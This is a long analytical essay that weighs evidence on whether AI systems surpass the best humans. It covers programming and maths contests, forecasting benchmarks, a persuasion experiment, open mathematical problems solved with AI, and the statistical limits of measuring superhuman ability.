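A contest can also reward a solution better than the one its organisers had in mind, which a test with an answer key can't do. Between the two finals, the Japanese company Sakana AI entered an agent in a four-hour AtCoder optimisation contest. The agent combined several companies' models, finished ahead of 804 people, and found an algorithm that outperformed the one the problem setters had expected.

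In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last after nine submissions. The winning team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to AI News' *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals* (2025). Google's system solved ten, enough for second place. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) notes that one of the ten was a problem no university team solved. Google's system failed on two problems that teams did solve. The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were correct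 but did not examine the system that produced them.

The chipmaker Nvidia's win on the 2026 IOI problems shows how much computing power can contribute. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describe a model they trained specially for such contests. For each problem, their method generates up to 200 candidate programs, submits ten that differ from one another, and uses the scores to guide the next batch. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions the rules allow. They adapted this method for the live run, which followed the contestants' time limits but had no IOI supervision.

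Tests on the 2025 problems show how much the search added to the model's score. A version of the model not adapted to the contest averaged 304 points when it wrote one program per problem, far below the 438.3 needed for a gold medal. With five rounds of search, it averaged 502. Contestants may submit as often as the system did, but they can't write a thousand programs for one problem in an afternoon.

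Newer general models seem to need less help. By late October, Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) listed Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra at 100% on a benchmark of IOI problems, at $5 to $7 per test. Past problems are public, though, so some may have leaked into training data.

At the IMO, an AI system can now do no better than tie with the top human contestants. SpaceDaily's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) reported a human win because five contestants scored the full 42 points, while the Google and OpenAI systems each scored 35. In 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and RedNote both announced perfect scores, and seven of the 666 contestants also earned them, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. RedNote says that the companies received the problems after the contestants had finished, worked under a time limit, and sent their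 answers to the IMO's own markers. An investor who tried the same problems on four other leading models reported 42 points for each, though not under official conditions.

The IMO and the IOI also compare AI with school-age contestants. A system that beats them all is better than the best young people at these problems, but many adults who once won medals have since become much stronger mathematicians.

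### Forecasts

Forecasters can't look up the answer, because it doesn't exist yet. The usual measure of their accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. If the true chance of an event is $q$, the expected score is

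$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The term $q(1-q)$ comes from luck and is the same for every forecaster. Only $(p-q)^2$ depends on skill, and it is smallest when the forecaster states the true chance. This term is usually small, since a forecast that is wrong by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score.

Differences this small are hard to detect. Suppose two forecasters' average scores differ by 0.01, and the difference between their scores on each question has a standard deviation of 0.15. After $n$ questions, the standard error of the average difference is $0.15/\sqrt{n}$. For 0.01 to equal two standard errors, $\sqrt{n}$ has to be 30, so the comparison takes 900 questions. Those questions must also be independent, and fifty questions about one election provide much less information than fifty independent ones.

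The main public comparison is ForecastBench, which uses questions from prediction markets and questions that a program generates from data such as share prices and conflict deaths. Its human standard is a group of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

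"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weak standard when there are few questions. According to *The copier line* (2026), the superforecasters' score rests on 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions. With the standard deviation assumed above, 57 questions give a standard error of 0.02, so two forecasters' scores would have to differ by 0.04 to be clearly distinguishable. That is about as large as the superforecasters' entire Brier score on market questions, which Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) puts at about 0.039. The best AI's score was then 0.059, so the lead that superforecasters still had in the spring was only about one standard error, and neither that lead nor the parity in July is secure. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already reported parity on ForecastBench in November 2025.

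Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has objected to the July announcement. It mainly argues, in *Not So Fast*, that the human forecasts all date from 2024, while AI systems keep improving and now answer different questions. ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty, but the Forecasting Research Institute agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that with so many systems entering, one may eventually pass the human score by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the results on dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in early results. But all 17 are compared with the same human score, so they would all benefit if that score were too low.

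Another weakness of market questions is that a system can get a respectable score by copying the current market price. Forecasters receive that price, which already pools many people's judgment, and *The copier line* reports that no forecaster reliably beat it.

The forecasting site Metaculus compares teams of bots with professionals on live questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) lists four quarterly comparisons up to mid-2025. The professionals led in all four, and by the most in the last. By July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) estimated the best AIs at about 31 points and the top professionals at 36, and expected parity in about six months. The estimate is extrapolated from older trends, not taken from a direct contest. In Metaculus's Spring 2026 Cup, a bot came 33rd against 1,130 people. The best systems are clearly strong forecasters, but nobody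 has yet shown that one is better than the best people.

### Persuasion

Persuasion also has a measurable outcome, which is whether people change their minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either an AI or a person, and rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic.

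The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. Hackenburg and colleagues selected some of them through a tournament of 1,154 people. Others were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and earned bonuses for matching the AI.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
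| Tournament winners | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards, they made more factual claims but were not measurably more persuasive.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They raised 6.6 pence more per person than the control group gave, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised 21.3 pence more.

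This study goes further than most towards comparing AI with the best individuals. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each persuader's effect separately, and the highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. The individual estimates are imprecise because each debater had only about 18 conversations. But the debaters differed so little from one another that the study is unlikely to have missed an exceptionally persuasive one.

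The AI's lead seems to come from volume. The debaters took 95 seconds to write about 54 words, while the AI sent 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it performed the same as the coached debaters. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the number of claims predicted persuasion very well whether or not they were true. Whether this AI is superhuman or only as good as a champion therefore depends on whether speed counts as part of the skill. It would count for a campaign that wants votes, but not for someone who wants to know whether the AI argues better.

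Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The rules also favoured fast writers, since people couldn't paste prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Everyone was talking to a stranger, by text, with little at stake, so a friend or a doctor might be much more persuasive.

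### Storms and roads

Some of the best results come from systems that do only one thing. Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicts a storm's path and strength. Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared its forecasts with the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center up to 6 September. The model predicted paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and strength about equally well.

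The opponents are expert forecasters with all their usual tools, which have included AI models since June 2025. They are a much stronger reference group than most benchmarks have. However, the comparison covers only part of one season, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to be right or wrong together.

There is far more data on Waymo's driverless cars, and the comparison group is weaker. According to the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026), the cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been.

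"Comparable" means that the people drove in similar conditions, not that they drove well. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose they account for a tenth of the miles and half of the injury crashes. The other drivers' crash rate would then be about 56% of the average ($0.5/0.9$), and Waymo's rate, at 18% of the average, would be about a third of theirs. The cars would be safer than careful drivers as a group, but not necessarily safer than the best driver. Nobody knows who the best driver is, because few people drive a million miles in a lifetime and even a perfect record could be luck.

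Self-driving cars with a low crash rate can still make mistakes that most people wouldn't. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure.

### From winning to general ability

Contests have features that suit language models and that most work lacks. Winning a programming final is therefore limited evidence of general ability, even though the models that win can do much else, unlike chess engines.

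A contest problem has fixed rules and a good solution, and its statement contains everything a contestant needs. Scoring is also immediate, which makes repeated guessing worthwhile. Suppose each program a system writes has an independent 5% chance of being right. If the system can submit 50 programs and learn from hidden tests which ones pass, it solves the problem 92% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{50}$). A lawyer who writes 50 drafts of a contract has no such tests to identify a sound one.

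Two results from summer 2026 show that winning a contest can be a poor guide to other abilities. OpenAI's system beat the AtCoder finalists using a model comparable to GPT-5.6. In the same month, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the average person at the simple games of ARC-AGI-3, even when it could keep its reasoning from move to move. A person who had just beaten the world's best programmers would surely have done better at these games.

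Mathematics offers a closer comparison, because the subject stays the same and only the kind of problem changes. First Proof is a set of ten previously unseen problems, with answers judged against the work of top mathematicians. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported in June that the best model had scored six out of ten and that the models fell short of those mathematicians. A month later, AI systems had perfect scores at the IMO.

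## Problems that no one had solved

Unlike a contest problem, a problem that has been open for decades has no known solution, so a system that solves one can't have copied the solution from an answer key. A correct solution to a well-known open problem is therefore some of the most direct evidence that a system has done better than the best people at something. But one solution doesn't show how often the system could do the same again.

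### What one solution proves

The argument has three premises: the solution is correct, specialists had seriously tried and failed to find one, and the system did the decisive work. If all three are true, the system did something the best humans had not done, though they might have done it with another ten years.

In mathematics the first premise is unusually easy to check. Lean is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. It cannot check whether the formal statement of the theorem means what mathematicians intend, so a person has to read that statement, which is usually short. One of OpenAI's 2026 proofs takes 199 pages, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the formal statement of its theorem takes nine lines.

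The second premise fails more often than one might expect, because a problem listed as "open" may have a published solution that nobody had found. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them moved from "open" to "solved", but some had been solved years earlier, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). AI tools then helped to move about 100 more, and Scientific American reports that most of that help was a kind of improved literature search.

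A problem's age is also weak evidence of its difficulty. Suppose mathematicians have a 2% chance each year of solving any given problem of a certain kind. Of 1,000 such problems, about 200 would still be open after 80 years ($0.98^{80} \approx 0.20$), even though they were no harder than the 800 that had been solved. Failed attempts by many good people are stronger evidence that a problem is hard.

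### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. A rescaled grid does slightly better, with $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same is true of every arrangement.

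In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. It showed that for infinitely many values of $n$, some arrangement of $n$ points has at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. At that rate, the guaranteed number of pairs per point doubles only when the number of points grows by a factor of about $3 \times 10^{21}$. Even this slow growth is enough to refute the conjecture, which requires $\delta$ to shrink to zero as $n$ grows.

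OpenAI (2026) describes the model as general-purpose, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem. OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that Lijie Chen ran the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. Outside mathematicians also checked it and wrote a companion paper. The second premise is secure here because Noga Alon, a leading specialist, believes every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem.

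Erdős built his grid from numbers of the form $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of $-1$. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries create more unit distances. Number theorists knew these systems well but had not expected them to matter for points on a plane. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". In the same article, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman says AI systems can work for longer in difficult territory without getting overwhelmed.

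So each ingredient may have been only expert level. The result went beyond what people had done because one system knew two distant fields well and persisted. A generalist with expert knowledge in every field could produce many such results without surpassing the specialists in any field.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is a puzzle about a set of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Many practical problems in chip design and scheduling can be rewritten as versions of this puzzle. Every extra switch doubles the number of possible settings, so a few hundred switches have more settings than the observable universe has atoms.

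Shortcuts exist, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that none of them could avoid exponential growth. Their hypothesis is that every method needs at least about $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest puzzles with $n$ switches, for some constant $c$ above zero. If $c$ were 0.1, every ten extra switches would double the work. Researchers later showed that many other problems must be hard if the hypothesis is true.

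In October an internal OpenAI model refuted it with a method that takes $2^{o(n)}$ steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. The larger the puzzle, the more extra switches it takes to double the work. OpenAI had the proof checked in Lean and asked Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lead the outside review. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves, and OpenAI neither paid the reviewers nor asked them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo called the first version "completely unreadable", so the group wrote a clearer one before publication.

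The method is useless in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (switches and rules), and the observable universe has only around $2^{266}$ atoms. Szeider also read the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though for a slightly weaker bound.

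A second company's system reached the same result at about the same time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Two independent successes make luck a less likely explanation, but they may also mean that the problem was easier than people had believed. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

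### The invariant subspace problem

The invariant subspace problem asks whether every operator has an invariant subspace, a smaller space that the operator maps into itself. An operator is a rule that turns each vector (an arrow, or a list of numbers) into another while respecting addition and scaling. Rotating a globe, for example, leaves arrows along its axis unchanged, so the axis is an invariant subspace. The subspace must be closed (it contains the limits of its own sequences) and be neither the single point zero nor the whole space. Every operator on a space with finitely many complex dimensions, at least two, has such a subspace. The question was open for bounded operators, which can stretch vectors only by a limited factor, on a standard infinite-dimensional space called a separable Hilbert space.

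On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument. Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, less than two weeks earlier, on 20 November, while working with internal Claude models.

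### Counting the famous problems

To check whether individual successes were just a few memorable exceptions, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and looked at which ones had been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. Before that, the most resolved in a single year was four.

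Counting mentions is a sensible way to avoid choosing problems after seeing which ones AI had solved. But it measures fame better than difficulty, since papers often mention a problem because other results depend on it. The count also doesn't divide credit precisely between people and AI, because some recent solutions came from people who relied heavily on AI.

The three results described above overturn a conjecture, a hypothesis, and the hope that every operator has an invariant subspace, but counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The count therefore doesn't support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, where one success is enough and a system can try many candidates. If there were 60 AI results, the standard error of that fifth would be about five percentage points,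 so the difference from the human share could easily be due to chance, but an underlying share above half would be very unlikely. Leech and colleagues found almost the same proportion in a larger set of OpenAI results, 78 counterexamples out of 372.

### The missing denominator

A list of successes shows what a system can solve, but not how reliably it solves problems. A system that succeeds 1% of the time on 1,000 problems produces about ten solutions, and so does one that succeeds half the time on 20 problems. If each company announces only its ten solutions, the two announcements look alike, even though the second system would be fifty times as likely to solve a new problem.

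OpenAI's August announcement had this gap. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents "a selection of ten results" on problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) read that as $2,000 for each problem and pointed out that there was no report of how many other problems had cost that much and remained unsolved.

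Outsiders have tried to guess the success rate. theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of 2%. Understanding AI guessed 1% to 5% at most, and cited Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said the company had also tried other problems without success, including the Millennium Prize problems. Neither figure is good evidence, but both are far lower than ten out of ten suggests.

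Other releases and tests have stated how many problems they tried:

| System and problems | Tried | Solved | Share | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% | a few hundred dollars per problem |
| AlphaProof Nexus, conjectures about number sequences | 492 | 44 | 8.9% | not given |
| OpenAI's internal model, October release | about 4,000 | 372, of which about 234 in full | 9% (6% in full) | very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result |
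| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 | 3% | at most $300 per problem |

The AlphaProof Nexus counts come from a paper that Backlist quotes. According to Glitchwire's *Google DeepMind's AI cracks 9 long-open math problems for hundreds of dollars*, the system revises a proof until Lean accepts it or the run ends without a proof.

The October release is by far the largest. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of its results came with complete Lean proofs. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results, so outsiders can't learn much about how the model failed on the others.

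If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each of the 372 results cost about eleven times the reported amount, or very roughly $1,100 to $11,000. That is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary for the months or years such a problem might take. However, the averages don't cover one of the most admired results in the release, a long-sought limit on where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie. It did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and probably took far more computing. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens admits he had thought this result "complete science fiction".

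A fixed list of problems is better for comparing systems, because nobody can choose the problems after seeing the results. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 of the 652 problems that were still open on Bloom's site, chosen for interest and difficulty. Each AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without help. Astra solved two of them (3%), which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. The list is harder than it would have been a year earlier, because it contains only problems still open in August 2026, and AI had already solved some of the others.

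A low success rate does not by itself rule out superhuman ability. A mathematician who spent three hours on each of 4,000 open problems from across mathematics would be expected to solve close to none, so 6% may be far above any human's rate under the same conditions. A low rate would matter more in a field like medicine, where no tool like Lean can pick out the few correct answers.

### Solving and understanding

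On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Terence Tao et al., September 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. Human mathematicians usually gain understanding while solving a problem, since years of failed attempts teach them, and then their readers, why it is hard, but a company can get a proof from AI without anyone learning much.

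The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis fits this description well. The person who proposed the hypothesis could not read the first version, and the page for Anthropic's paper describes human understanding of it as "some parts". OpenAI's team still plans to set up a working group that will produce a proof people can read in full.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) replies that understanding can come afterwards. Aaronson has no doubt that the relevant mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the new ideas in the 372 October results if they understood them. The unit distance proof is a good example. Bloom's answer to whether it had improved people's understanding of geometry was "a moderated yes". The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted the proof's technique within a week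 to disprove another major conjecture.

Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different things. The medalists' argument does little to weaken the claim that the systems are superhuman at solving some stated problems, but it does weaken the inference that they are therefore superhuman mathematicians. People chose almost all of these problems, and choosing a good question is close to the kind of judgment on which METR found models weakest.

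The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows another limit. An elliptic curve is an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 - 2$, and its rank is roughly the number of independent solutions in fractions from which one can build the others. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that the searches used a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006, and that nobody yet knows whether ranks have a maximum. The new records show that AI can push a human method further, but they are little evidence that it can find a better method or determine whether a maximum exists.

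That criticism applies less well to the October release. The mathematician Roman Sauer writes in Proofs and Prompts that one of his favourite tricks appears in the solutions to two very different problems, and he calls those solutions "deeply creative". Mathematicians also reuse one another's tricks, so using a known method can't disqualify a result. The test is whether people who knew the method had seen that it would work on that problem.

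### Novelty outside mathematics

In September Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that Claude had not trained on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September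 2026).

Even if everyone involved is telling the truth, it is hard to say what the system achieved. Two groups that search the same public databases for similar patterns may well find the same enzymes independently. In that case, Claude's agents did impressive work quickly, but a human team had already done it. The decisive step may also have been human if people pointed the agents towards a promising family of enzymes.

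Novelty is easier to establish in mathematics because the problem is public before anyone solves it. The unit distance conjecture had been in print for 80 years, and anyone who had refuted it would have had good reason to say so. No one had published a question that the enzyme system answered, so establishing its novelty requires showing that nobody had already found it, including people who had not yet published. Correctness is also less clear-cut for the enzyme system, whose function was still unknown in early October, than for a proof, which is finished once every step has been checked.

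### The 1911 test

Even in mathematics, most of these systems answered questions that people had already asked. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a more demanding test, in which a system is trained only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915 (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, October 2026).

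By 1911 most of the ingredients of general relativity existed. Physicists had special relativity and knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Einstein had noticed that gravity and acceleration feel the same to someone in a closed box. The test would therefore measure whether a system can identify which facts matter and build a new theory around them, when no list of open problems contains the question in its final form.

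This test would be difficult to run. Current models learn from trillions of words, and far less text survives from before 1912, so a failure might only mean that the system had too little training text. The text would also need cleaning, because a scanned book from 1905 may include a modern preface, and a single paragraph about curved spacetime could spoil the result. Developers usually train models further on problems with known answers, and they would have to write all of these problems without using later physics.

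The people running the test would also know the answer. A prompt such as "consider whether space might be curved" would give away much of the discovery. If the system produced 10,000 theories, a modern physicist could quickly pick out the right one, which nobody could have done in 1911. A fair test would make the system commit to one theory and its predictions. In 1911 Einstein calculated that starlight passing the edge of the sun would bend by 0.83 arcseconds. The finished theory gives about twice that, so the system should get the larger number without anyone telling it that the smaller one is wrong.

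A system that rediscovered general relativity would be compared with one person, Einstein, who took about eight years and had help with the mathematics. If it succeeded in a week, it would be much faster than he was, but it would have found the same theory.

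## Measuring above the best human

Evaluators could mark the 1911 test because physicists have since worked out general relativity. No such answer exists for work that nobody has yet done well. If experts write the answer key anyway, it contains their mistakes, and a system that avoids those mistakes loses marks.

### When the experts are wrong

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines testing chess programs in 1970 by having grandmasters grade their moves. The test would have worked for decades, because the programs were much weaker than the graders and mostly lost marks for real blunders. It would have begun to fail by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters prefer aren't always the ones that win.

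Suppose chess programs are graded on how often they match grandmasters' moves, and the grandmasters pick the best move in 70 of 100 difficult positions. A program that copied them would score 100, and a program that always found the best move would score 70. The grades would rank weak programs correctly, but once a program had caught up with the grandmasters, further improvement would lower its score.

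In Manheim's other main example, an AI system may detect a cancer on a medical scan that no radiologist can see yet. The radiologists' answer key lists the patient as healthy, so evaluators count the detection as a false alarm.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 scans, radiologists find 100 cancers and miss another 40. Two AI systems each flag 95 of the cancers the radiologists found. The first flags nothing else, while the second also flags 30 of the 40 they missed. All of the first system's flags are correct when scored against the radiologists' readings, but only 76% of the second's are (95 of 125). When scored against the true diagnoses, the first system has found 68% of the 140 cancers and the second has found 89%.

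### Waiting for the outcome

A hidden cancer usually becomes visible in time, so evaluators can correct the answer key later. Manheim doubts that anyone would bother, but that seems too pessimistic because the check can be small. About 0.4% of the patients whom the radiologists considered healthy have a hidden cancer, so 30 patients picked at random would include 0.12 such cases on average. If even three of the 30 flagged patients were later found to have cancer, the probability of getting that many by chance would be less than one in 3,000.

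The comparison is most reliable if nobody acts on the system's alarm, because early treatment may prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it. Evaluators can avoid both this problem and the wait for outcomes by using old scans from patients whose later history is on record. Some cancers grow too slowly to appear even in those records, so evaluators would still mark the system wrong for finding them.

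Outcomes are much less useful for judging treatments. If a system recommends a drug that doctors consider harmful in that situation, they will refuse to give it, and nobody will learn what would have happened. A trial could settle whether the system's plans are better by randomly assigning patients to its plan or a specialist's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%, the trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group. It would also need approval from people who believe some of the plans are wrong. Manheim's argument is therefore much stronger for treatment than for diagnosis.

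Even a good outcome measure may show only part of a system's ability. Manheim points out that driverless cars keep to the speed limit, so their crash records can't show whether they would remain safer than people at much higher speeds.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Another approach is to combine many tests, so that no single one has to cover the whole range of ability. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each benchmark still has its own answer key or scoring rule. The method estimates how able each model is and how difficult each benchmark is from the pattern of scores:

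$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit makes two models' ratings comparable even if they were never scored on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link their benchmarks.

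The curve also shows why the scale becomes unreliable at the top. Take a slope of 0.2 and two models whose abilities are 20 and 40 points above the hardest benchmark's difficulty. Their expected scores are

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4}} \approx 98.2\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-8}} \approx 99.97\%$$

On a test of 200 questions, the first model makes about four mistakes and the second probably makes none. But a perfect score on 200 questions is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, so it shows only that a model is at least 21 points above the test, not whether it is 40 or 400 points above.

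Mistakes in the answer key make this worse. If the key is wrong on 2% of the questions, the two models score about 96.2% and 98.0%. Fitting the curve without allowing for these errors would place them 16 and 19 points above the test, so their 20-point gap would look like a 3-point gap. The curve can include a lower maximum score for each benchmark, but the evaluators would have to know that maximum to within a small fraction of a percentage point.

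Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best models would gain twenty points, and so go from 50% to 98% on such a test, in about 17 months.

According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Hong reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. With a slope of 0.2, a five-point lead multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, raising a 50% score to 73%. As on Arena, only differences between ratings are meaningful, so scoring 174 to GPT-5's 150 doesn't make Fable 5.2 16% more capable.

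The difficulty of the hardest benchmarks is the least certain, though these benchmarks matter most for the best models. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates that difficulty because few models had yet done well on those tests. Anthropic uses its own version of the index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, reports that most of the benchmarks were below the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, which made the model's rating less certain.

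### Placing people on the scale

The ECI rates only AI models. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* tries to add people by treating groups of them as if they were models. It fits the same kind of curve to the groups' published scores on the same benchmarks.

| Group | Estimated ability | Rough ECI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | 105 |
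| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | 125 |
| Experts in the field | 2.54 | 145 |
| Committees of experts | 2.97 | 153 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | 184 |

The last column converts ratings on this scale to the ECI, using two models rated on both. Gemini 2.5 Pro has 2.54 on this scale and about 145 on the ECI, and GPT-5 has 2.81 and 150. By this conversion, Fable 5.2's 174 would be far above committees of experts and ten points below the top performers. But Epoch's margin of error for Gemini alone means the top performers could be anywhere from 167 to 197, so Fable 5.2 could be above or below them.

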